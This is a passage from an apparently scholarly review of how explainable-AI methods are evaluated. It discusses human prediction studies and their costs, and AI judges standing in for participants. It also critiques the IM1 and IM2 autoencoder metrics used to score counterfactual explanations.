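Most of these participants were online workers or students. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the technical report on the experiments by Lage and colleagues, most participants were under 35 and 93% lived in the United States or Canada. Lage and colleagues designed the tasks with experts in mind, and more than half of the recruits failed to qualify. Excluding them removed people who were clicking through for the money, but the accuracy figures therefore describe people who were already good at this sort of logic.

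Kim, Meister and colleagues had to simplify the explanations. One of their four methods produces a tree with 511 decision points and up to ten steps to an answer, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. A bird expert might have coped with the full tree or found different faults in it. *HIVE* acknowledges that an ideal evaluation would use experts or a system's real users.

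The objection is weaker for many counterfactual explanations, because people refused a loan are mostly laypeople too. An online sample may resemble them fairly well in knowledge of machine learning, but less in motivation, since nobody in these experiments had just been refused a mortgage. The Karlsruhe study sampled only engineering students, about half of them studying computer science, who are a less natural stand-in for loan applicants.

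### Credit for near misses

Most prediction studies mark each answer right or wrong, which works badly when there are many possible outputs. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, using a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. They asked 86 people to predict an AI player's next move on four occasions, and 10, 3, 3 and 80 of them got it exactly right. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, researchers have little chance of detecting that one explanation works better than another. Right-or-wrong marking also gave someone who picked the AI's second choice the same mark as someone who picked its thirteenth.

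They proposed using the AI's own evaluation of the moves to give partial credit. If the AI chose move â and the participant predicted move a, then:

loss in value = V(â) − V(a)

where V is the AI's estimated chance of winning after a move minus its chance of losing. Loss in rank is how many places below the AI's choice the predicted move comes in its ordering. The two can disagree. Picking the second-best square always costs one place, but on one turn in the study it cost about 1 percentage point in value and on the next about 4.

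Partial credit helped only slightly in practice. Marking guesses as right or wrong had shown no significant differences between groups given different explanations. Partial credit showed one, on the first move, where people who received a particular pair of explanations guessed worse (p = 0.04). One such result among several tests could easily be due to chance, and partial credit revealed nothing new in data from an earlier study of 124 people. Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that some of the clustering is genuine, as when a move obviously wins the game and almost everyone sees it.

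A loan decision has only two outcomes, so a prediction of it can't earn partial credit. But a researcher could ask participants how much an applicant would have to earn to be accepted, and score each answer by its distance from the actual threshold. Someone who guesses £44,000 when the threshold is £45,000 has clearly understood more than someone who guesses £80,000.

Koujalgi and colleagues deliberately ignored speed because they wanted to encourage careful thought and avoid penalising people who like to take in all the information before answering. But ignoring speed can hide differences between explanations. On accuracy alone, Lage and colleagues would have found no significant difference between a simple set of rules and a complicated one.

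### The cost of asking people again

Paying participants is often cheaper than researchers expect. One of the studies in *HIVE* cost $70 for 50 people, and Kim, Meister and colleagues argue that researchers could budget for this as they do for computing. They think the main obstacle is the time and skill needed to design a study and build its interface, and they published their code for others to reuse.

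Larger studies cost more. At the rates they paid, 900 participants would have cost Lage and colleagues $2,700, and 1,000 would have cost Friedler and colleagues $3,500, before fees. Friedler and colleagues then had to repeat their full experiment because the survey had incorrectly displayed some of the participants' earlier working. But small samples can miss real effects. Warren and colleagues calculated that they needed 126 people for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

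Even a cheap study takes time to repeat, and a developer may change a method many times before publishing it. Buçinca and colleagues, who argue for realistic tasks, accept that using them to evaluate every advance could slow the field. They want cheaper tests that correctly predict how a system will perform in real use.

Some researchers now use AI models in place of human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an AI judge predicted whether a forecasting model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same when its inputs changed. It was right 53% of the time without a written explanation and 58% with one, a difference that was not significant. This kind of test is quick to rerun, but its result can depend on which AI does the predicting. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the weaker AI's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about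 15.

The same explanations can also help some predictors and mislead others. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models, ranging from small to very capable, predicted the behaviour of other language models that had been trained to explain themselves. The explanations helped the weak predictors and misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. A developer who tested them with only one AI predictor could have concluded either that they help or that they mislead, and would still need human participants to find out which is true for people.

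## The case for scoring each counterfactual against the training data

A developer who can't run a new study after every change to a method can score the counterfactuals directly. Van Looveren and Klaise define interpretability as how well a counterfactual fits the training data, especially the examples of the target class, and they measure that fit.

### More bedrooms in the same space

Van Looveren and Klaise show why the target class matters with the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. The owner wants to know what would raise the model's valuation above that figure, and adding bedrooms alone would be enough. This counterfactual is valid and very sparse. It is also fairly close to the training data overall, because only one feature has changed. But it is unusual among houses valued above £500,000, because it still has the floor area of a cheaper house, so they do not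 consider it very interpretable.

A counterfactual that adds only bedrooms could mislead a homeowner. Expensive houses tend to have more bedrooms partly because they are bigger, and an owner who took the advice literally would divide the existing space into many tiny rooms. A counterfactual that also added floor area would be less sparse, but it would give the owner a better idea of what houses in the higher price band are like.

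Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, adopt the same standard and give a reason to expect that it helps people. An example that is likely under the training distribution, they argue, will look familiar to the user and therefore realistic. They use Bayes' rule to show how closeness to the target class relates to closeness to the data overall:

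p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) · p(x′)

The left side is how likely the counterfactual x′ is among examples of the target class y′. On the right, p(x′) is how likely it is in the data overall, and p(y′ | x′) is the probability that an example like it belongs to the target class. The house with extra bedrooms has a fairly high p(x′) but a low p(y′ | x′), because few houses of that size are worth more than £500,000, whatever value the model gives this one.

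The argument from familiarity is plausible, but it assumes that users know roughly what the training data look like. Most people know what an expensive house is like, but fewer know what a typical successful loan application contains. To someone who doesn't know, a very typical counterfactual may look no more familiar than an unusual one.

### A score for every explanation

Schut and colleagues accept that human evaluation provides the ground truth about interpretability. But they decided against it because it is not automated, is hard to scale, and does not suit the frequent checks that tuning requires.

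One of their experiments illustrates the last reason. Their method uses a group of neural networks instead of one, and they wanted to know how many it needed. They computed IM1 for groups of up to 50 networks, with and without an extra training procedure, and found that the scores stopped improving after about ten networks. To learn this from people, they would have needed new participants for every group size, or much longer sessions.

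Van Looveren and Klaise also used their metrics this way, trying a range of settings on each dataset. In their main experiment, on handwritten digits, they generated 9,000 counterfactuals on an ordinary laptop. If a person took ten seconds to rate each image, rating all 9,000 once would take 25 hours, and a researcher would want several ratings of each.

Another advantage of scoring every counterfactual is that it assesses individual explanations, whereas a human study usually produces an average for a whole method. If people predict a model's decisions correctly 70% of the time with a method's explanations, an applicant still doesn't know whether the explanation in their own letter is good. A bank could score each counterfactual before sending the letter, and search for another if the score was poor. This would be very useful if a poor score reliably indicated a poor explanation.

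Scoring counterfactuals against the training data costs less than running a human study, but it isn't free. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on computed metrics for explanations. They list IM1 and IM2 together as "Autoencoder Plausibility" and point out the overhead of training one autoencoder per class. For ten digits, that means ten autoencoders, plus an eleventh trained on all the digits for IM2. Dembinsky and colleagues count savings in time and money among the advantages of computed metrics but still call human evaluation the gold standard.

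Researchers still score counterfactuals against the data, though often with other measures. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *CEL*, a software library with 18 datasets and 14 methods, including Van Looveren and Klaise's. They divide the training data by the class the model predicts and estimate the density of each class across the space of possible inputs. A counterfactual scores well if it lies where its target class is dense. They repeat the procedure five times on different splits of the data, which would hardly be feasible with human participants.

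IM1 and IM2 are also still in use. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) reports IM1 alongside a simpler measure, the average distance from the counterfactual to training examples of the target class. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses both IM1 and IM2 on lending data and other tabular data. It also reports diversity, because a method can get low scores by producing nearly the same counterfactual for everyone.

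### How IM1 and IM2 work

Both metrics rely on the fact that an autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. In Van Looveren and Klaise's experiment on breast cancer data, each example consists of 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The autoencoders compress these to six numbers, then reconstruct all 30. Six numbers can't hold 30 unrelated measurements, so an autoencoder reconstructs the measurements accurately only when they are related to one another as they were in its training data.

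An autoencoder trained only on expensive houses would learn, for example, that six bedrooms go with a large floor area. Given the small house with extra bedrooms, it would probably return a house with more space or fewer bedrooms, and the difference between the two houses would be its error.

IM1 compares the errors of two such autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class:

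IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_target(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖² + ε)

Here x′ is the counterfactual and AE(x′) is an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences across features. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. IM1 is about 0.5 if the target-class autoencoder has half the error of the original-class autoencoder, and about 2 if it has twice the error. A lower score means that the counterfactual fits the target class better relative to the original class.

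IM2 compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes:

IM2 = ‖AE_target(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

The numerator is the squared difference between the two rebuilt versions of the counterfactual. The counterfactual itself appears only in the denominator, as the sum of the absolute values of its features. Van Looveren and Klaise divide by this sum to make scores comparable across classes. The numerator relies on the idea that an autoencoder trained on all ten digits can rebuild an image as whichever digit it most resembles. If a counterfactual meant to be a 3 still looks like a 5, this autoencoder will return a 5, while the one trained only on 3s will return something else. If it really looks like a 3, the two should return similar images.

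They illustrate both metrics with an image of a 5. A search without their new term changes it slightly, and the classifier then labels it a 3, though it still looks more like a 5. With the new term, the search changes more of the image and produces a fairly clear 6.

| Counterfactual made from the 5 | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor 3 | 1.81 | 0.15 |
| Clearer 6 | 1.04 | 0.12 |

Both scores rank the 6 as the better counterfactual, as most people would. But its IM1 of 1.04 means that the autoencoder for 6s reconstructs it with about 4% more error than the autoencoder for 5s does. On this measure, the image that Van Looveren and Klaise present as interpretable fits its original class slightly better than its target class.

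This may reflect the autoencoders more than the image. The two networks are trained separately, and one may reconstruct images better or have an easier digit to learn, so a score of 1 does not reliably separate good counterfactuals from bad ones. The same problem affects the table, where the score for the 3 depends on the autoencoder for 3s and the score for the 6 depends on the autoencoder for 6s. The gap between 1.81 and 1.04 is probably large enough to reflect a real difference, but a gap of a few hundredths between different digits would mean little.

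### A search guided by prototypes

The new term comes from the other half of Van Looveren and Klaise's paper, which is a method for generating counterfactuals. Like Wachter and colleagues, they start with the original input x and look for a change δ, so that the counterfactual is x′ = x + δ. The full version of their search minimises:

c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto

- *Prediction*: L_pred is the probability of the original class minus the probability of the most likely other class, with a floor of −κ. In the experiments κ was 0, so this term stopped having any effect as soon as another class was ahead. The weight c has to be high enough for the class to change at all.
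- *Size of the change*: ‖δ‖₁ adds up the absolute changes and ‖δ‖₂² adds up their squares. The search also sets very small changes to zero, which leaves more features untouched.
- *Autoencoder*: L_AE = γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² penalises counterfactuals that an autoencoder trained on all classes rebuilds badly. Earlier researchers had introduced this term to keep counterfactuals close to the training data.
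- *Prototype*: L_proto = θ‖ENC(x′) − proto‖² penalises distance from a typical example of another class. ENC is the compressing half of an autoencoder, so the search measures this distance between compressed versions.

The autoencoder term cannot distinguish a good 5 from a good 3 because it is low for both, so the search can arrive at a "3" that is really a 5 with a few altered pixels. The prototype term counters this by pulling the counterfactual towards one particular class.

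To build the prototypes, Van Looveren and Klaise run the classifier on a sample of the training data and group the examples by predicted class. In each class other than the original one, they average the K compressed examples nearest to the compressed original input. The nearest of these averages becomes the prototype. The search is pulled towards this prototype, so a 4 will usually move towards the digit it already most resembles. These prototypes are averages, whereas those in the 2016 pilot were real photographs.

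An intermediate value of K works best. With very few examples, the prototype sits close to the boundary between the classes. Adding more moves it towards the typical examples and improves the scores. When Van Looveren and Klaise averaged the entire class, the scores got worse again, which they attribute to including examples that lie near other classes.

The method doesn't need an encoder for data with few features. It can use a real example of another class as the prototype and measure the distance in the original features, as it did with the breast cancer data.

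Categories such as education need extra work because it isn't obvious how far a bachelor's degree is from a doctorate. Van Looveren and Klaise infer the distances from the other variables, treating two levels as close if the people who have them are similar in other ways. On US census data, this put the levels in the expected order, from dropouts to doctorates. An older method, based on the frequency of each level, placed dropouts between people with associate and bachelor's degrees. Any claim that a counterfactual is close to the data depends on choices such as how to measure these distances.

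The prototypes also speed up the search, and Van Looveren and Klaise list speed as a requirement alongside interpretability. When researchers can only query a model, they have to estimate the effect of each pixel by raising and lowering its value, which takes 1,568 predictions per step for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Because the prototype already pulls the image towards another class, Van Looveren and Klaise could drop the prediction term and query the model once per step to check whether the class had changed. This cut the time for 100 steps from about 55 seconds to about half a second.

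### What the prototype term did to the scores

In the main experiment, Van Looveren and Klaise ran the search three times on each of 50 test images per digit, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six versions of the objective. All six versions penalise the size of the change.

| Other terms in the search | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.1 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.4 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
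| Prediction, prototype | 3.1 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| Prototype | 1.9 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype term to the basic search reduced IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16 and IM2 by about a third. The autoencoder term helped much less and hardly changed IM2. The margins of error on IM1 are 0.03 or less, so the prototype term almost certainly improves the scores.

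However, the average IM1 is above 1 in every row. Even with the best version, the original-class autoencoder reconstructed the typical counterfactual slightly better than the target-class autoencoder did.

In the table, IM1 worsens from 1.16 to 1.21 when the autoencoder term is added to the prototype term. But Van Looveren and Klaise also halved the weight of the prototype term, from 200 to 100, in the versions that had both. The weaker pull towards the prototype, rather than the autoencoder term, could account for the difference.

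The improvement on the breast cancer data was larger. IM1 fell from 2.07 to 0.94 with the prototype term, and to 0.88 without the prediction term. IM2 fell from 0.765 to 0.147. These averages come from only 19 examples, with five runs of the search on each. If Van Looveren and Klaise treated the 95 results as independent, their margins of error could be too small by a factor of up to about 2.2. Even then, the ranges for 2.07 and 0.94 would not overlap, so the improvement in this experiment is probably real. It is less certain that the true average is below 1, since the reported margin on 0.94 is already 0.10.

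Schut and colleagues could not reproduce the second result. They ran the prototype method using Van Looveren and Klaise's code and got an average IM1 of 1.12 on the digits, slightly better than the 1.21 in the table for the same version. On the breast cancer data they got 2.81, three times the published figure and worse than the published score without prototypes. They used 100 test examples, then tried again with 19, and still could not match the published figure.

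They trained a different classifier on a smaller share of the data, so both results may be correct. But this qualifies the claim that computed scores are repeatable. Although the same autoencoders will always give a counterfactual the same score, scores in different papers may not be comparable, because each group has trained its own classifier and autoencoders.

The counterfactuals with better scores were also less sparse. On both datasets, the basic search changed the inputs least and had the worst IM1 and IM2 scores. Van Looveren and Klaise measure sparsity by both the size and the concentration of the changes, so their measure also covers proximity. This trade-off follows from their definition, because making an image of a 5 really look like a 6 requires changing more than a few pixels.

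They argue that the extra changes on the breast cancer data make sense. The 30 measurements describe ten attributes of the nuclei, such as radius and texture, with three values for each: the mean, the error and the worst. The basic search changed fewer values but spread the changes over relatively many attributes. The search with prototypes more often changed several values of the same attribute. If the worst radius goes up, the mean radius should usually go up too, so a counterfactual that changes both describes a more realistic sample.

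That is a good argument about realism, but the experiment did not test whether a doctor would find the longer list of changes easier to understand.

### Judging by eye

Van Looveren and Klaise had no participants, and instead used example images to connect their scores with what people can interpret. In one example, the original is a 2 and the classifier labels all the counterfactuals 0. The images from the two searches without prototypes still look like a 2, while the other four are recognisably a 0. Readers can check this for themselves, and can do the same for other digits with the examples in the appendix.

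Inspection of this kind is reasonable for digits, because nearly everyone knows what a 0 looks like, but it is much weaker than a study. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human evaluation is prone to confirmation bias, especially when a system's developers do it, and that the few examples shown may be the favourable ones. Readers of a machine-learning paper also know which images they are supposed to prefer.

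The experiments also did not test whether people who recognise a counterfactual as a 0 can predict what the classifier would do with the next 2. For the breast cancer data, few people could tell by looking at 30 measurements of cell nuclei whether they were typical of a benign sample, so the claim that the counterfactuals are more interpretable depends on the metrics and on the argument about related measurements.

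Van Looveren and Klaise cite no evidence that people understand counterfactuals better when IM1 and IM2 are low. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* later found that standard metrics generally correlate only weakly with people's ratings.

### A search that aims at what the score measures

The results are also somewhat circular. The prototype term pushes the search towards typical examples of the target class, and IM1 measures whether the counterfactual resembles examples of that class, so the improvement in the score is unsurprising. A method that ignored the original input and returned a real training example of the target class would probably score very well too, although it would explain little about the decision.

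The evaluation is only partly circular. The search never uses the class-specific autoencoders that compute IM1, and in the breast cancer experiment it uses no autoencoder at all. The improvement therefore can't come from exploiting flaws in the networks that compute the scores. But the search still targets a property very close to the one the metrics are meant to measure.

Van Looveren and Klaise ran a separate statistical test that partly answers this objection. The test comes from Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison*, and compares several sets of generated samples by how well each matches real data. It measures the mismatch with MMD, the same quantity that the method in the 2016 pilot minimises when choosing prototypes. Simply declaring the set with the lowest MMD the winner would be unsafe, because small differences may be noise. The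 test therefore uses that set as a reference and checks whether each of the others is significantly worse. A rejection means that it is. (Van Looveren and Klaise's appendix states the hypothesis the wrong way round.)

They compared the counterfactuals from the six versions of the search with real test images of the same digit, repeating the test 100 times for each digit. Only five of the ten digits had more than 200 counterfactuals from every version, and for those five, most of the rejections were for the two versions without prototypes. One version had produced just eight 1s, since it is hard to turn another digit into a 1 with small changes.

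The test does not depend on autoencoders but compares 256 features taken from the classifier just before its final layer, so the advantage of the prototype versions is not merely a product of how IM1 and IM2 work. But the counterfactuals are supposed to explain that same classifier, and the test still measures closeness to the target class, which the prototype term is designed to increase. The test also scores whole sets, so it could not replace IM1 for scoring a single explanation.

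When Van Looveren and Klaise pooled all the digits, the test rarely rejected the counterfactuals from the basic search. Most of these still looked like good examples of their original digits, so as a group they resembled the data well. This supports the researchers' insistence on measuring closeness to the target class, since a measure of closeness to the data as a whole would have given the near-adversarial images a good score.

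The same distinction later revealed a weakness in their own method. In *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) used MMD instead of IM1 and IM2 to compare the prototype method with a new one on heartbeat recordings. Across all recordings, the prototype method matched the data slightly better, with a squared MMD of 0.027 against 0.035 for the new method. Within each class it matched the data less well, with 0.22 against 0.096 for heartbeats that the model classed as normal and 0.21 against 0.15 for abnormal ones. Its counterfactuals were realistic heartbeats, but they still resembled their original class, and the changes often looked adversarial.

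## Whether the scores detect unrealistic counterfactuals

A low IM1 or IM2 should mean that a counterfactual fits the training data of its target class. If the scores fail to measure even that, it hardly matters whether a good fit helps people. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, checked this by scoring counterfactual images from three methods whose results look very different:

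- *Gradient search* is Wachter and colleagues' method. On images it tends to make slight, scattered changes that look adversarial.
- *Prototype search* is Van Looveren and Klaise's method. In these experiments its images mostly looked no more realistic than those from gradient search.
- *The generative method* uses a neural network that can both classify images and produce them. It makes larger changes, and the results look more realistic.

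Hvilshøj and colleagues judged realism by eye, and the generative method is their own, from an earlier paper. That method explains its own network, while the other two methods explain an ordinary classifier, so some of the differences may come from the models. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to compare the scores, not find the best method.

The experiments used three sets of images. FakeMNIST consists of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, each with a random new label encoded by coloured pixels in the top-left corner. The digit is irrelevant to the label, so a good counterfactual changes only the corner. The second set is MNIST itself. The third, CelebA-HQ, contains photographs of faces, and the counterfactuals add or remove makeup.

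| Images | Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Fréchet distance | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 1.22 | 0.49 | 253 | 88% |
| | Prototype | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310 | 56% |
| | Generative | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 100% |
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| | Prototype | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| | Generative | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces | Gradient | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
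| | Prototype | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| | Generative | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

Lower is better in the first three columns of scores. The last two columns are alternatives to IM1 and IM2, explained below.

FakeMNIST is the fairest test because nobody has to judge by eye which pixels should change. The generative method ranks first on all four scores, and Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the scores behave as expected. But the prototype search ranks second on IM1, while the gradient search ranks second on the other three.

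On the real digits, the generative method again scores best on both IM1 and IM2. IM1 no longer distinguishes the other two methods, although the prototype term clearly improved IM1 scores in Van Looveren and Klaise's own experiments.

On images of faces, the most realistic method ranks last on both scores. Hvilshøj and colleagues say that the scores fail to distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones. One could go further and say that IM1 ranks the methods in the wrong order, because the differences in score are small but the margins of error round to zero, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

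### Why IM1 stays close to 1

The more of an image that is irrelevant to the class, the closer IM1 comes to 1, whether the counterfactual is good or bad. In a photo of a face, for example, most of the image has nothing to do with makeup. Suppose that hair, background and lighting give each of the two autoencoders an error of 100. In a good counterfactual, the makeup might add 2 to the error of the autoencoder trained on faces with makeup and 10 to the error of the other. IM1 is then 102/110, or 0.93. Without the shared error it would be 0.2. This does not explain why the generative method scored slightly above 1 on faces. That score may be related to how much more of each picture the method changes.

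Images of digits have less irrelevant content, but the design of the autoencoders may cause a similar problem. Schut and colleagues, following Van Looveren and Klaise, used autoencoders that compress 784 pixels to 196 numbers with filters that cover three pixels by three. At that scale, a stroke in a 3 looks much like a stroke in a 5, so an autoencoder trained only on 3s could learn to copy strokes in general and would then rebuild a 5 quite well.

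Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that the problem affects more than one design. They studied autoencoders used to detect faults and intrusions, a use that depends on the same assumption as IM1, that a network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. They prove that this assumption is false for linear autoencoders, the simplest kind. A linear autoencoder learns a flat surface through the training data and perfectly rebuilds every point on that surface, however far the point is from any training example.

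If every expensive house in the data had exactly 40 square metres per bedroom, the houses would lie on a line, and a linear autoencoder could store each one as a single number, its position along that line. A counterfactual house with 500 bedrooms and 20,000 square metres is on the same line, so the autoencoder would rebuild it without error. Its IM1 would be close to zero unless the original-class autoencoder rebuilt it equally well.

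For non-linear autoencoders, Bouman and Heskes give a proof for one simple dataset and report experiments on others. In small artificial datasets with two features, and in real images, they found points far from the data that the networks reconstructed almost perfectly. The networks also reconstructed points well in the gaps between clusters. This is a problem for counterfactuals because a search that stops just past the decision boundary may well end up in such a gap. Their work shows that these failures occur in practice, but not how often a counterfactual search would run into one.

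Very small changes can also get a fairly good IM1 score. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that a tiny change adds almost nothing to the error, even if neither autoencoder preserves it. Schut and colleagues' results for JSMA, an adversarial attack they included for comparison, may be an example. JSMA changes the input as little as possible, and they say it does not produce realistic explanations.

| IM1 (average) | Attack | Prototype search | Schut and colleagues' method |
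|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Boston house prices | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

IM1 separates their own method from the attack. But the attack scored about the same as the prototype search on digits and far better on the other two datasets. The prototype search may have worked badly in their experiments on the cancer data, where they could not reproduce its published score. But they had no such trouble on digits, where the attack still matched the prototype search's score with less than a third of the total change.

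Averaging also distorts IM1. Scores of 0.5 and 2 differ from 1 by the same factor in opposite directions, yet their average is 1.25. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) reports figures that show a small effect of this kind. For its counterfactual digits, the average error was 3.37 with the target-class autoencoder and 3.32 with the original-class one. The ratio of these averages is 1.02, but the average of the individual ratios was 1.07. Averaging may also have pushed Van Looveren and Klaise's results further above 1.

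### Why a black image can score well on IM2

In one of Hvilshøj and colleagues' examples, an almost black image has a better IM2 than a legible 8. A black image contains almost nothing to reconstruct, so the two autoencoders produce nearly the same output and IM2's numerator is tiny.

Van Looveren and Klaise divide by the size of the image to make classes comparable, but IM2 still depends on brightness because the difference in the numerator is squared and the size is not. Suppose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Halving every value dims the image but leaves the digit the same. If both autoencoders then return images half as bright, the difference between them also halves, so its square falls to a quarter. The size of the image falls to a half, so IM2 halves.

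Many researchers instead store pixels on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, as Hvilshøj and colleagues did by default. Black is then −0.5, so a black image has the largest possible size, and dividing by that size lowers its score even further. Hvilshøj and colleagues confirm that darkening images generally lowers IM2.

Schut and colleagues had already dropped IM2 because it failed a simple check. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST, then scored two sets of images. One contained real MNIST digits from the target class, which are as close to the training data as a counterfactual could be. The other contained random images from EMNIST, a different collection of handwritten characters. IM1 differed significantly between the two sets, but IM2 did not.

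IM2's formula may explain this, because it compares two rebuilt images with each other and never with the counterfactual itself. If both networks have learned to copy strokes, each will turn a letter A into an A, and the score will be low even though neither was trained on letters.

Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, reached the opposite view of the two scores. They compared their own generator of counterfactual digits with the prototype search on 10,000 test images. The average IM1 was nearly the same, at 1.21 and 1.20, but their generator had the better IM2, at 0.091 against 0.120. They also showed two cases in which the digit from the prototype search looked less realistic and had a worse IM2 but a much better IM1. They concluded that IM1 often fails to reflect how interpretable a counterfactual is.

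Schut and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because they compared whole sets of images and knew in advance which set should score better. Labaien and colleagues chose two examples and judged them by eye, and IM2 was the score on which their method did better. They had also trained their generator to produce images that an all-class autoencoder reconstructs well, which may lower IM2 more or less directly. But Schut and colleagues' test was easy. A score that separates digits from unrelated characters may still fail to detect a few altered pixels in a 5, so IM1's success on that test does not contradict Labaien and colleagues' two examples.

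### One method, many scores

Hvilshøj and colleagues also scored the same counterfactual digits on both pixel scales, training new autoencoders for each.

| IM2 × 100 | Pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.55 | 2.46 |
| Prototype search | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Generative method | 0.17 | 1.47 |

The order is the same in both columns. But if one paper reported 0.53 for the prototype search on the first scale and another reported 1.47 for the generative method on the second, a reader who compared the two numbers would conclude that the prototype search was nearly three times as good.

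Much of the change comes from the denominator, which is the size of the image. The counterfactual digits that Mahajan and colleagues generated had an average size of 107 on the scale from 0 to 1, because most pixels in a digit image are black and count as 0. On the other scale, black and white pixels both count as 0.5, so the 784 pixels add up to at most 392. The same image can therefore be up to 3.7 times as large, which would reduce IM2 by the same factor if the autoencoders behaved identically. The actual reductions were 4.5-fold, 3.7-fold and 8.6-fold, so the retrained autoencoders must also have made a difference, at least for the generative method.

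Mahajan and colleagues reported an IM2 of 0.012 for their method, about a tenth of any score in Van Looveren and Klaise's paper. Hvilshøj and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the pixel scale, but the scale seems to have the opposite effect. Mahajan and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 1, which produced higher scores in Hvilshøj and colleagues' own experiment. On Van Looveren and Klaise's scale, the gap would probably have been even wider.

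The scores that different groups have published for the prototype search on MNIST show that the absolute numbers mean little. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022) reported another set in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, where they used the prototype search as a baseline.

| Who computed the scores | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Looveren and Klaise (all terms, early version) | 1.26 | 0.129 |
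| Labaien and colleagues | 1.20 | 0.120 |
| Schut and colleagues | 1.12 | not reported |
| Sanchez and Tsaftaris | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues, 0 to 1 | 1.04 | 0.019 |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues, −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The first row has the figures that Mahajan and colleagues reprinted from an early version of Van Looveren and Klaise's paper, which differ slightly from those in the later version. The highest IM2 is about 24 times the lowest, even though both results used the same pixel scale. The groups trained different classifiers and autoencoders, and they chose target classes differently. Sanchez and Tsaftaris picked them at random, which is harder than letting the search move to the nearest digit. The range for IM1 is wider than most of the differences between methods that these papers report, even though it looks narrow.

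Papers also differ in how they describe or compute the scores. Schut and colleagues describe the denominator of IM1 in their text as the error of an autoencoder trained on all classes, but their formula, like the original, uses the autoencoder trained on the original class. Anyone who followed the text would measure whether an autoencoder trained on one class reconstructs the image better than one trained on all classes, not whether the image has moved from one class to another. Mahajan and colleagues print both formulas without the squares. If they also computed IM1 that way, their scores are closer to 1, so that a score of 1.56 with the squares would be 1.25 without them.

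Sajja, Mukherjee and Dwivedi (2023), in *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations*, changed IM2 to divide by the original-class autoencoder's error instead of the size of the counterfactual. Their version doesn't reward dark images in quite the same way, but its values can't be compared with IM2 values from other papers. It can also rank methods in the opposite order from IM1. When they tested two ways of training the autoencoder that guides the prototype search on the breast cancer data, one gave an IM1 of 1.16 and an IM2 of 0.35, and the other gave 1.43 and 0.10.

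Mahajan and colleagues suggested the simple improvement of publishing the numerator and denominator of each score separately. They did not know whether their own low IM2 came from better agreement between the autoencoders or just from brighter images, because Van Looveren and Klaise had published only the ratio. With both parts, a reader could spot a method that does well by darkening its images. The reader could also tell whether an IM1 of 1 means that both autoencoders rebuild the image well or that both fail. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution, in which everyone uses the same trained models and a fixed pixel scale.

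### Other scores, and what each one misses

The simplest alternative is the average distance from a counterfactual to the nearest few training examples of its target class. It needs no autoencoder, and anyone with the data can repeat it exactly. But the result depends on how distance is measured, which is difficult for images. Moving a realistic 7 two pixels to the left changes many pixels, while an adversarial change alters few. The score also penalises unusual counterfactuals, even when they describe a house or loan applicant that could exist.

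The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides the distance to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the target class, so a higher score is better. Like IM1, it is a ratio, so it can fail to detect that a counterfactual is far from all the training data. A counterfactual at distances of 2 and 1 scores the same as one at distances of 200 and 100, although the second is far from the data. Van Looveren and Klaise organise training examples by class in a similar way when they have no encoder.

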